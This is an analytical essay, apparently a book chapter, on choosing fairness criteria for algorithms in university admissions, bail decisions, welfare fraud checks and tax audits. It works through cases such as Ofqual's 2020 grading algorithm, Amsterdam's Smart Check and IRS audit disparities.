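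An auditor can check parity without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. Parity is the right correction when there is good evidence that a group's records understate its reliability by roughly the amount of the gap, because the additional loans then go to people who can repay them. Without such evidence, it risks the harm that Liu and colleagues describe. A public lender could remove most of that harm by forgiving unpaid loans and not reporting them to credit bureaus, but taxpayers would bear the cost.

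Individual fairness is a poor rule for approvals if it forces the lender to hold a lottery, since some loans then go to people at 0.3. It suits prices and loan sizes much better, because these can change gradually with risk. Applicants at 0.501 and 0.499 could get nearly the same terms instead of opposite decisions. The principle also helps applicants whom a lender has treated unequally. At Associates National Bank, for example, an English and a Spanish application with the same score and different outcomes would have been enough to raise the question of unequal treatment. Such comparisons matter more under the new federal rule, which leaves borrowers to prove that a lender intended to treat them differently.

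## Which model fits university admissions

A university has a fixed number of places, so admitting one applicant means turning another away. A lender, by contrast, can approve every applicant it expects to repay, if it has the money. Levelling down is less of a danger in admissions because any place one group loses goes to somebody else, but it is hard to decide who has the better claim to that place.

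Universities also disagree about what they are trying to predict. They may want students who will get good grades, graduate, excel in a profession or contribute to campus life, and each target produces a different ranking of applicants. Grades are easy to record but depend on the choice of course. Graduation does little to separate applicants at a selective university, where nearly everyone graduates. Vaguer targets, such as character, leave more room for prejudice. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the American application essay to elite universities' covert attempts to limit the number of Jewish students, who were doing well in entrance exams.

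An applicant's value to a class can also depend on who else gets in, which a score calculated for one applicant at a time cannot capture. An orchestra with ten flautists and no bassoonist has a reason to choose a bassoonist over an eleventh flautist, even if the flautist plays better. From 1978, the US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument for considering race in admissions, on the ground that students learn more in a diverse class. *Assessing Affirmative Action's Diversity Rationale* (Chilton, Driver and colleagues, 2022) reports that critics on the right objected that this favoured less deserving applicants, while critics on the left called it a subterfuge.

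Colleges' efforts to admit a diverse class do not explain every gap between groups. *The Disparate Impacts of College Admissions Policies on Asian American Applicants* (Grossman, Tomkins and colleagues, 2023) found that selective US colleges were less likely to admit Asian American applicants than white applicants with comparable test scores, grades and activities. Preferences for alumni's children and for certain regions explained part of the gap. The researchers point out that a college could have treated these two groups alike while still favouring under-represented minorities.

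### The test-fairness debate of the 1960s and 1970s

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and federally funded universities, psychometricians tried to define a fair test. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the test maker Educational Testing Service, proposed fitting a single line that predicts college grades from test scores. The test is biased against a group if the line consistently predicts lower grades than the group's members earn. Her fairness criterion is close to calibration. Cleary compared Black and white students at three colleges and found little evidence that the SAT was biased in this sense. Later, larger studies found that it predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

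In 1966, Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as giving people with equal probabilities of success unequal chances of a job. This is individual fairness with the probability of success as the similarity metric. Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test, and that institutions should select people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, a condition that Hardt and colleagues named equal opportunity in 2016. Robert Linn described predictive parity, also in 1973, but did not advocate it. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined what is now called equalized odds.

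To see how these definitions disagree, suppose that the lender's 2,000 applicants apply to a college with 1,000 places, and that each applicant's score is their chance of graduating. The college can expect at most 810 graduates, by admitting all 700 applicants who score 0.9 and any 300 of the 600 who score 0.6.

| Definition | Modern equivalent | Admitted from A / B | Chance of admission at 0.6, A / B | Expected graduates |
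|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linn | Predictive parity | 714 / 286 | 71% / 29% | 810 |
| Cleary and Guion | Calibrated scores with one cutoff | 650 / 350 | 50% / 50% | 810 |
| Thorndike | None in common use | 575 / 425 | 25% / 75% | 810 |
| Petersen and Novick | Equalized odds | 537 / 463 | 28% / 88% | 795 |
| Cole | Equal opportunity | 526 / 474 | 9% / 91% | 810 |
| Equal selection rates | Statistical parity | 500 / 500 | 0% / 100% | 810 |

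Cleary's definition concerns only the test, so its row is based on a college that uses one cutoff and chooses by lottery among applicants who score 0.6. In the other rows, the lottery odds differ by group. An applicant from group B who scores 0.6 has a 29% chance of admission under Linn's definition and a 91% chance under Cole's. Five of the six rules produce the same number of graduates only because so many applicants are tied. Equalized odds produces 15 fewer graduates because the college also has to reject about 49 people in group A who score 0.9 and admit people with lower scores instead.

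Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that several of these definitions conflict, 45 years before the similar theorems about risk scores. He expressed each definition as a required correlation between test scores and group membership. If college grades have a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores, Cleary's definition requires 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Thorndike's requires 0.2, and a third, related to equalized odds, requires 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The three agree only if the test predicts grades perfectly or the groups do equally well in college. Oddly, Cleary's definition allows a stronger correlation between test scores and group membership when the test predicts grades less well.

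Research on such definitions almost stopped after 1976. Petersen and Novick thought colleges should instead decide how much they valued each possible result, including reducing disadvantage, and maximise the total value. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Cole's later verdict that the work had produced "no generally agreed upon method" for deciding whether a test is fair. Even so, from 1981 until Congress banned the practice in 1991, the US Employment Service ranked job applicants only against others of their own ethnic group. Test makers turned to a narrower problem and still check whether people of equal ability from different groups do equally well on each question. This check can identify a faulty question, but it doesn't determine who should be admitted.

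### Predictors that see race

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, revived the idea of separating predictions from values. They argue that a college that prefers a fairer class should still predict success as accurately as it can, using race if that helps, and then act on its preference by setting different cutoffs for different groups. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) reaches the same rule in theory for a college with no legal constraints.

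They tested the argument on a national survey that followed Americans from their early teens in 1988 into adulthood. They compared 4,274 white students with 469 Black students, all of whom went on to a four-year college. One model predicted college grades without using race, a second used race, and a third adjusted the students' school records so that Black and white students had the same averages. They then ranked students separately by race under each model, which let them choose any racial mix and see how many admitted students would have low grades.

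*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports that when 14% of admitted students had a grade average below 2.75, Black students made up 7% of the class under the race-blind model, 11% under the adjusted model and 19% under the model that used race.

The gain came from ranking Black students more accurately. School records predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, but the race-blind model had to treat a given record the same way for everyone. It put some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth, while the model that used race put them in the safest tenth. A college that relied on the race-blind model would reject these students and admit weaker Black applicants in their place.

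The result depends on setting a separate cutoff for each race as well as using race in the model. If a test predicts higher grades for Black students than they get, as later studies found for the SAT, a model that uses race will predict lower grades for them on average than a race-blind model. With one cutoff for everyone, a college using the race-aware model could then admit fewer Black students, even though the model ranked them more accurately. The sample of Black students was also small, and the same grade average may mean different things at different colleges. The study is good evidence that ignoring race can harm Black applicants, but the 19% figure is not a forecast for any real college.

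### Removing race from a working ranking model

*Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) studies a model much closer to actual practice, using four years of applications, 59,833 in total, to a highly selective, engineering-focused American university. Staff used to review applicants in order of their test scores. When the university made tests optional, it began ordering applicants by machine-learning scores instead. Position in the queue matters because the class may fill before staff reach equally good applicants near the end.

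The researchers built a similar model to predict, from past decisions, whether the university would admit each applicant. They trained it on three years of applications and tested it on the 15,540 from the fourth year. The university wanted to review the top-ranked 20% first. The table shows who was in that group when the model used all the data and when the researchers removed certain features.

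| Features removed | Under-represented minorities | Low-income | First in family at college | Actually admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| Race and ethnicity | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Intended major | 52% | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| Everything applicants can't control, such as race, sex and family background | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |

Removing race cut the share of under-represented minorities in the pool by 62%. The pool's average test score rose from the 97.0th percentile to the 97.8th, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. Lee and colleagues conclude that diversity fell without a meaningful gain in academic merit.

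The evidence on diversity is stronger than the evidence on merit. The model was trained on decisions made when the university could consider race, and minorities were 51% of the students it admitted, so a large fall in their share was likely once the model no longer had race as an input. The two measures of merit are weak, and neither shows how well applicants would have done as students. Test scores leave little room for improvement near the top of the scale, and about a third of applicants did not submit any after tests became optional. The other measure, whether the university admitted or waitlisted an applicant, repeats the university's past judgement.

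The study also measured how much an applicant's place depended on chance. Lee and colleagues retrained the model 1,000 times on random samples of the same past applications. If *M*₁ of the *M* models put an applicant in the top pool and *M*₀ do not, the probability that two randomly chosen models agree about that applicant is

1 − 2*M*₀*M*₁ / (*M*(*M* − 1)).

They called a result arbitrary if this was below 0.95, meaning that fewer than about 97.5% of the models agreed. With all the data, 9% of applicants were consistently in the top pool, 60% were consistently outside it, and 31% had arbitrary results. Since the pool holds 20% of applicants, more than half of its places went to people whom an equally reasonable model might have left out. Without data on race, only 5% were consistently in the pool and 42% had arbitrary results, so about three-quarters of the places depended partly on chance.

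Consistency alone does not show that a method is fair. A simple ranking by level of mathematics and then by test score would give the same order every time, but it was worse at finding the applicants the university admitted or waitlisted. Universities also train only one model, not 1,000, and applicants cannot see how easily the result could have been different.

*The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* (Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria, 2025) estimates the effects of these policies across many colleges from 2012 to 2020 admissions data. It finds that the effects depend on how selective a college is, so results from one elite university do not apply to American colleges in general.

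### England's exam grades in 2020

English universities usually make offers that depend on grades in A-levels, the exams taken at the end of school. When the government cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic, the regulator Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. Ofqual then used an algorithm to keep teachers from inflating grades.

For most classes, the algorithm relied on the ranking and the school's past results, and ignored the teachers' grades. Let *c* be the share of the school's recent students who got a certain grade in the subject. Let *q* be the share of this year's class that national data would predict to get it, based on their exam results at 16, and *p* the same prediction for the school's earlier classes. If those earlier exam results were available for everyone, the share of this year's class that would receive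 the grade was

*c* + *q* − *p*.

Suppose 10% of a school's past students got an A, although national data predicted 20%, and the prediction for this year's class is 30%. The algorithm would give an A to 20% of the class, which in a class of 30 means the top six students in the teacher's ranking. The seventh would get a lower grade, however good their work was.

This kept national results close to those of earlier years, and Ofqual found no sign in its own analysis that the process had introduced bias against particular groups. But the algorithm lowered nearly 40% of teachers' estimated grades. An outstanding student at a school with no history of top grades had little chance of getting one. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because there was too little data to adjust them, which helped private schools, where such classes were more common. After protests, the government abandoned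 the algorithm four days after results came out and let students have their teacher's grade if it was higher.

The main injustice was that two students with the same ability and the same earlier results could get different grades because of how previous students at their schools had done. A check of group averages could not reveal this. Individual fairness identifies it directly, since a school's past results are not a relevant difference between two students' work. After the withdrawal, some universities had to find extra places because teachers' estimates were much more generous than normal exam grades.

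### The Texas tool for doctoral applicants

The computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin would have needed an estimated 700 hours a year to have two members of staff review every application to its doctoral programme. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe the system they built to reduce this work. It estimated the probability that the committee would admit each applicant and converted this into a score from 0 to 5, so staff could check the clear cases quickly and focus on the borderline ones. The system reduced full reviews per applicant by 71% and total reviewing time by at least 74%.

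GRADE learned from past admissions decisions. It could use grades, test scores, research interests, residency status, letters of recommendation and the reputation of an applicant's previous university, which it classed as elite, good or other. It also considered how often the department had admitted people from that university. If *n*⁺ is the number admitted and *n*⁻ the number rejected, it estimated the admission rate as

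(α + *n*⁺) / (α + *n*⁺ + β + *n*⁻),

where α and β keep the estimate moderate when there are few past cases. With α = 1 and β = 9, a university with no admissions from 20 applications would get an estimate of 3%, and one with six would get 23%. GRADE actually used a related quantity, the log odds, but the effect was the same. A new applicant from the first university started at a disadvantage because of decisions about other people.

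GRADE lacked some useful information, such as publications and awards, and it didn't use personal statements because they hadn't improved its predictions. Waters and Miikkulainen told reviewers to pay particular attention to what the model lacked. But in December 2020, Inside Higher Ed reported that some applications had only one human reviewer. Steve Rolston, a physicist at another university, said that seeing a low score would inevitably bias that person.

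GRADE's creators said that the model gave race and gender no weight when both were available as features, and took this as evidence that the committee's decisions were neutral. This is weak evidence because the model used a method that drops features unless they add enough to its predictions, and it kept only 58 of 427. It could have dropped race because other features, such as previous university, already carried the same information. Comparing scores and later results between groups would have been a better test, but a researcher interviewed by Inside Higher Ed saw no sign that anyone had done this.

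The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020. The university told Texas Standard that the system had become too difficult to maintain and had never made the final decisions. In a tweet quoted in the AI Incident Database, the department gave a different reason, saying it was aware that such systems could encode bias.

Even a perfectly calibrated GRADE score would have measured only how often the committee admitted similar applicants, not how often those applicants succeeded. A model like this can save time but cannot correct the committee's mistakes.

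Universities have since used AI for other parts of admissions. For applications in the 2025–26 cycle, Virginia Tech replaced one of the two human readers of its short essays with an AI model. A second person reads an essay if the model's score and the first reader's score differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. This second reading catches obvious errors but not a prejudice that the model and the first reader share. Caltech has used an AI interviewer to question applicants about research projects they submit. In the European Union, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply to admissions systems.

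### US law and enrolment since 2023

In 2003, the Supreme Court restricted numerical methods in admissions when it struck down a University of Michigan system that gave minority applicants a fixed number of points. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) noted that this was a particular problem for algorithms, because any preference in an algorithm has a measurable size. In June 2023, the Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina and ended race-conscious admissions at nearly all US colleges, so those colleges may not use the race-aware model of Kleinberg and colleagues or separate cutoffs by race.

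The ruling lets applicants write about how race has affected their lives, and lets colleges give credit for the courage or ability this reveals. But colleges may not use essays to bring back indirectly the system the ruling struck down. A model that raised an applicant's score whenever an essay mentioned being Black would probably be illegal, while one that raised it for evidence of perseverance might be legal. A university would find it hard to prove which of these a complex model was doing.

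The main legal dispute is now about proxies for race. *Affirmative Action* (Hoxby, 2025) lists race-blind alternatives such as preferences based on family circumstances or geography, guaranteed places for the top students at every school, and indices that combine every variable that helps to predict race. An index built to predict race is much harder to defend than the others, some of which colleges can have good reasons to use even if they ignore race. For example, a student who scores high at a badly funded school may have more potential than one who gets the same score after private coaching.

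Courts have so far allowed some race-neutral rules adopted partly to increase diversity. In 2024, the Supreme Court twice declined to hear challenges to such rules at selective public high schools, in Virginia and Boston. In February 2025, the US Department of Education told colleges that choosing neutral criteria in order to change the racial make-up of a class was also illegal. The Department of Justice issued similar warnings about proxies for race in July 2025. A federal judge struck down the Education Department's guidance that August on procedural grounds, without deciding whether choosing criteria for that purpose is legal.

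Proxies can also distort decisions within every group. In *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, Zitzewitz (2025) studied the University of California, Los Angeles, which state law barred from considering race. After protests in 2006 over low Black enrolment, the university adopted a more holistic admissions process, which raised the share of under-represented minorities among admitted students by about 3 percentage points. The process had a larger effect on who was admitted within each racial group. Admission rates fell for applicants who had high test scores but came from families with low incomes and little education. Zitzewitz explains that a college that cannot favour minority applicants directly will favour people of every race whose applications resemble theirs.

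California's experience suggests that such methods do not fully replace racial preferences. The state banned these preferences at its public universities in the late 1990s, and Gupta reports in *California's long-standing affirmative action ban hints at what's to come* that the alternatives fell far short.

Changes in Black enrollment since the national ruling vary widely between universities. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Black students fell from an average of about 13% of the entering class in earlier years to 5% in 2024. At Yale, they remained at 14%. At Harvard, they fell from 18% in 2023 to 14% in 2024 and about 12% in 2025. These figures do not isolate the effect of the ruling, because colleges also changed their recruitment and test requirements, and some students do not state their race.

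### Choosing a rule for admissions

A university should first say what it is selecting for, and keep predictions of academic success separate from its other aims. A score that mixes likely grades with athletic talent and family connections cannot be checked against any outcome. If the academic prediction is separate, an auditor can test its accuracy, and the public can debate how much the other factors should count.

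The academic estimate should be calibrated, since staff will read it as a probability. Calibration is difficult when school records predict success differently by race and the law forbids a model to use race. A US college can reduce the error by collecting better information about applicants' circumstances, such as which courses their school offered and how their classmates did. England's algorithm shows why information about a school should help staff interpret a student's work but never determine the student's grade.

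Individual fairness is more useful here than in lending because admissions staff exercise so much discretion. Comparing similar applications can reveal the kind of gap Grossman and colleagues found between Asian American and white applicants. The similarity metric has to include every difference the university considers relevant, from grades to the instrument a musician plays. Writing these differences down would force the university to state openly whether they include having a parent who attended.

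Statistical parity is a poor requirement, partly because it depends on who applies. In the example with one cutoff, the college admits 350 of 1,000 applicants from group B. If its recruiters persuaded another 1,000 people from group B with scores of 0.3 to apply, the college would reject them all, and the group's admission rate would fall from 35% to 17.5% without anyone losing a place. As in lending, parity makes more sense when faulty records explain the gap between groups. Even then, a US college cannot set racial quotas, but it can replace the faulty measure.

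Equal opportunity requires the university to decide which applicants deserved a place. If the target is graduation and 95% or more of the applicants in every group would graduate, the condition is almost the same as statistical parity. With a more demanding target, such as high grades, the university would have to estimate how rejected applicants would have done. Many of them study elsewhere, so the university has more evidence about them than a lender has about refused borrowers, but grades from different universities are hard to compare. Here too, equal opportunity works better as a warning than as a requirement.

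Partial lotteries suit admissions better than they suit any other decision considered so far. In the example, drawing lots among the 600 applicants with a 0.6 chance of graduating gives people with equal prospects equal chances without reducing the number of graduates. Extending the lottery to everyone would reduce that number from 810 to 726 under the individually fair lottery, with chances of 80%, 50% and 20%, and to 600 if everyone had the same chance, as in the simulation by Nilforoshan and colleagues. A university should therefore admit the clearly strongest applicants directly, reject those who are unlikely to cope, and draw lots only among those it can't reliably tell apart.

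Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this middle group can be large. They propose averaging many models to make rankings more stable, which is worth doing. But a stable difference of a fraction of a point may still not predict who would be the better student, and choosing by lottery would be more honest. Dutch medical schools used lotteries for decades, giving applicants with better school grades better odds and, in later years, admitting those with the highest grades automatically.

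Opponents can fairly say that a lottery ignores real differences that a careful reader might notice, and that rejected applicants may resent losing to chance. A lottery also preserves any bias in the measure that decides who enters the draw. On average, the winners will have the same racial mix as the people in the draw, so a university that wants a more diverse class has to find and prepare more strong applicants before the draw.

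## Which model fits bail and fraud investigation

In bail hearings and fraud investigations, selection is a burden, unlike selection for a loan or a college place. A court selects defendants to jail before trial, and a welfare office selects claimants to question about their bank records and perhaps visit unannounced at home. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that a person in Denmark compared a benefits investigation to "sitting at the end of the gun".

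In lending, the people with the strongest claim are applicants who would repay, and equal opportunity protects them by equalising true positive rates. In bail and fraud cases, they are people who would commit no crime or have claimed honestly, and the matching protection is equal false positive rates. Levelling down is also more serious in these cases, because a court could equalise those rates by jailing more harmless people from the group it used to treat better.

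A fraud investigator can find out whether a claimant cheated and close the case, but a mistaken detention is never discovered, because nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### When arrests stand in for crime

A score can match arrest records exactly and still be wrong about who commits crimes. Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, X and Y. In each group, half have a 50% chance of committing another crime and half have a 25% chance. Police watch group X more closely and arrest 80% of its reoffenders, but only 40% of group Y's.

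| | X, riskier half | X, safer half | Y, riskier half | Y, safer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Commit a crime | 250 | 125 | 250 | 125 |
| Arrested again | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Score (chance of arrest) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The score is perfectly calibrated to arrests in both groups, but it makes group X look twice as dangerous as group Y. A score of 0.2 means a 25% chance of crime in X and 50% in Y. If the court jails defendants who score above 0.3, it will jail half of group X and nobody from group Y.

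An auditor would see a problem in the false positive rates, which are 43% in X and zero in Y when measured by arrests. But making the measured rates exactly equal would also be a mistake. If the court jailed the riskier half of each group, it would treat the groups identically, yet the measured rates would be 43% in X and 47% in Y, because more of Y's offenders escape arrest and so appear harmless in the records.

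Biased records also distort estimates of how much fairness rules reduce accuracy. Critics argue that these rules endanger the public by making predictions less accurate. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply that accuracy is a poor measure when the recorded outcome is biased. Suppose the court can jail 500 people and draws 250 by lot from the riskier half of each group, instead of taking all 500 from X. Its share of correct decisions falls from 72.5% to 67.5% when judged by arrests, but stays at 62.5% when judged by crimes.

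Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also reanalysed the COMPAS data with causal methods and concluded that models like COMPAS worsen the racial bias already in the records. But they acknowledged that there is no reliable data on who commits crimes. Without it, nobody can show that two groups offend equally often or calculate how large a correction the scores need.

Enforcement can also reinforce its own errors. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes policing systems that send officers to places with recent crime. They then discover more crime there, which seems to justify sending more officers. This can happen even when the starting records are random.

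### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Welfare offices also learn about errors mainly from the people they choose to investigate. In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the city's welfare investigations were finding nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

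The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes a procedure in which one employee checked each flagged application, another investigated it and a third made the final decision.

The city defined fairness as an equal false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in their group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The newsroom behind Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* tested the system by sending code to the city, which ran it on confidential data and returned the totals. The original model gave these results:

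| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing wrong (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Equalizing the city's chosen measure across the two groups would also not protect honest applicants equally. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants had nothing wrong, compared with 40% of the others. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants who had nothing wrong, compared with 26% of Dutch ones.

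To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. In a test on applications from 2021 and 2022, this almost removed the gap between the two nationality groups, but it widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

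In mid-2023, the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating.

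The extra investigations probably happened because the cutoff for flagging people was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain, but chance may have contributed because the pilot was small. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 women and 8.2% of 800 men, a gap of that size would arise about one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike.

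The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but admitted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

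### Who gets a tax audit

Tax authorities can measure errors more reliably because they audit some people at random. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combines nearly 72,000 random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) with about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black, *b*, from their name and neighbourhood. With *a* = 1 for an audited taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, their first estimate of the Black audit rate was

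Σ*ba* / Σ*b*.

A taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a person in this rate and 0.3 of a person in the rate for everyone else. This mixes the two groups, so it understates the gap. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against *b* and takes the difference between the line's values at *b* = 0 and *b* = 1. It overstates the gap if people with high values of *b* face more audits for other reasons, such as low income. The researchers checked both assumptions against North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race.

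The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. This means the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. Using the random audits, the researchers simulated other ways of choosing the same number of claimants:

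| Returns chosen for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest wrongly claimed credits, if known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest wrongly claimed credits, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Most unpaid tax of any kind, if known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most unpaid tax of any kind, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The IRS chose to look mainly for wrongly claimed credits, and Black claimants more often claimed a child who did not qualify. The people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black, so targeting hidden income instead reverses the racial gap in audits.

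As the second row of the table shows, a fairness check that only compares a model's errors across groups cannot reveal that officials have chosen the wrong thing to predict. A system that perfectly identified who had wrongly claimed the most would never audit an honest person, so its false positive rate would be zero for both groups. It would still audit Black claimants almost twice as often.

Changing the target would raise audit costs, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the additional unpaid tax found would more than cover the higher costs, though the IRS might have to audit fewer claimants at first.

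In a letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) confirmed the study's general findings. TIGTA, the Treasury's tax watchdog, followed up in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). By then the IRS had cut its audits of claimants, adopted a new scoring model and developed two more to test, one aimed at business expenses. But it had no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. It also still lacked the Social Security numbers of many fathers, particularly Black and Hispanic ones, which makes it harder to confirm that a child qualifies.

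### Equal false positive rates or one cutoff

The case for equal false positive rates is strongest when the state burdens some people to protect everyone. The public benefits from detention and fraud checks, but harmless people suffer from the mistakes. If harmless people in one group go to jail twice as often as those in another, they bear more than their share of the burden of public safety. This objection holds even if no one meant to discriminate.

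The argument for a single cutoff in bail decisions is the one Long makes about grading papers. A defendant has no reason to wish they belonged to the other group if the court would have made the same decision either way.

But the argument holds only if the score measures the right thing. Long points out that if judges read a risk of rearrest as a risk of crime, the scores may be miscalibrated for their purpose, which has the same effect as using different cutoffs. In the example with groups X and Y, a single cutoff of 30% for the risk of arrest amounts to a cutoff of 37.5% for the risk of crime in X and 75% in Y. A defender of the single cutoff should therefore object to a court that uses this arrest cutoff as strongly as a defender of equal error rates would.

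The cutoff also has to reflect how bad each mistake is. If jailing a harmless person is ten times as bad as releasing someone who offends, as in Blackstone's maxim, the best cutoff is a 10/11, or 91%, probability of offending. In the COMPAS data, police rearrested only about six in ten of the defendants rated higher risk. A court that applied Blackstone's ratio to pretrial detention would detain very few people based on such a score.

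Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that minimises a weighted total of false positives and false negatives while allowing only a small difference between groups in false negative rates. To set the weights, the institution must state how serious it considers each kind of error. But in bail, a false negative is a released defendant who offends. A court that mainly wants to protect defendants who would not offend should limit the difference in false positive rates instead.

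### Detaining people on a prediction

Some critics object to detaining people because of predicted risk at all. A risk score shows a judge how often people with similar records were arrested. The defendant has not committed the predicted crime and can still choose not to, and no court has convicted them of the present charge. Long finds it plausible that pretrial detention violates the rights even of people who would have been arrested again, and that abolishing most of it would be fairest. If he is right, even correct predictions lead to wrongful detentions, so equalising error rates cannot make the practice fair.

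Defenders can answer that a judge without a score also generalises from past cases, and that potential victims have rights too. In 1987 the US Supreme Court upheld the detention of dangerous defendants. The objection is harder to answer when it concerns only group-based predictions. A threat against a witness is evidence of the defendant's own intentions, whereas a prediction from a defendant's youth is based only on what other young people have done. Past convictions fall in between, because they record the defendant's own acts but predict new ones only by comparison with other people.

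The accuracy of current tools strengthens the objection. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence and report that pretrial tools have an area under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the target outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so random guessing would give 0.5. Suppose 5% of defendants would commit a violent crime if released, and a tool flags half of them and 15% of everyone else, which is consistent with that range. Among 1,000 defendants, it would flag 25 who would commit such a crime and about 143 who would not.

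Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find that very few studies of these tools report calibration, although the case for a single cutoff depends on it. Introducing scores has had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, partly because judges often override them. It is unclear when those overrides help. In one 2025 comparison, the advice of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, was harsher on cash bail than judges' decisions and produced more false positives.

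A standard risk score also doesn't measure how much detention or any other condition would change the defendant's behaviour. *Triage Score* (2026) proposes a counterfactual instrument for pretrial decisions and uses a randomised trial in Utah to assess and improve the Public Safety Assessment. The paper notes that defendants may stay in jail on other charges even when a judge doesn't require cash bail. Researchers who treat that decision as release will therefore misjudge some of its effects.

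Fraud investigation is easier to defend because officials investigate their suspicions before taking money away. But Amsterdam's advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates argued that running every applicant through the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### If a high score brings help

The Dutch digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. In such a system, a false positive sends someone a letter they did not need, while a false negative leaves someone without money they are owed. Equal true positive rates then matter more than equal false positive rates, because the people the system should find have the strongest claim.

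When scores are used to offer help, biased records can still do harm, but to the under-policed group. If the court in the earlier example offered job training to everyone who scored above 0.3, it would offer 500 places to the over-policed group X and none to the under-policed group Y, even though Y's riskier half needed training just as much.

In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts suggests that it may be better to prevent fraud than to investigate it afterwards. A welfare office could, for example, use its model to find applicants who are likely to make mistakes and help them with the form. A single cutoff on need is easier to defend for this kind of help than for bail, because the worst mistake is failing to offer help to someone who needs it, and the office can correct that by letting people apply for themselves. The help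 must be voluntary, though, because a compulsory programme with home visits is partly a burden, and people wrongly selected for it have reason to complain.

### Choosing a rule for bail and investigations

For fraud and tax checks, officials should choose the target before any fairness condition and defend it in public. They should also investigate a small random sample, as the IRS does, to learn about people they would not otherwise suspect. If the target is sound and the scores are calibrated, a single cutoff is the best way to choose cases, because it sends investigators where they are most likely to find a problem. If false positive rates differ widely between groups, officials should look for bad records or missing information. They can also make their mistakes less harmful by continuing payments during an investigation. The IRS, by contrast, conducted about two-thirds of its audits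 of credit claimants before paying the refund.

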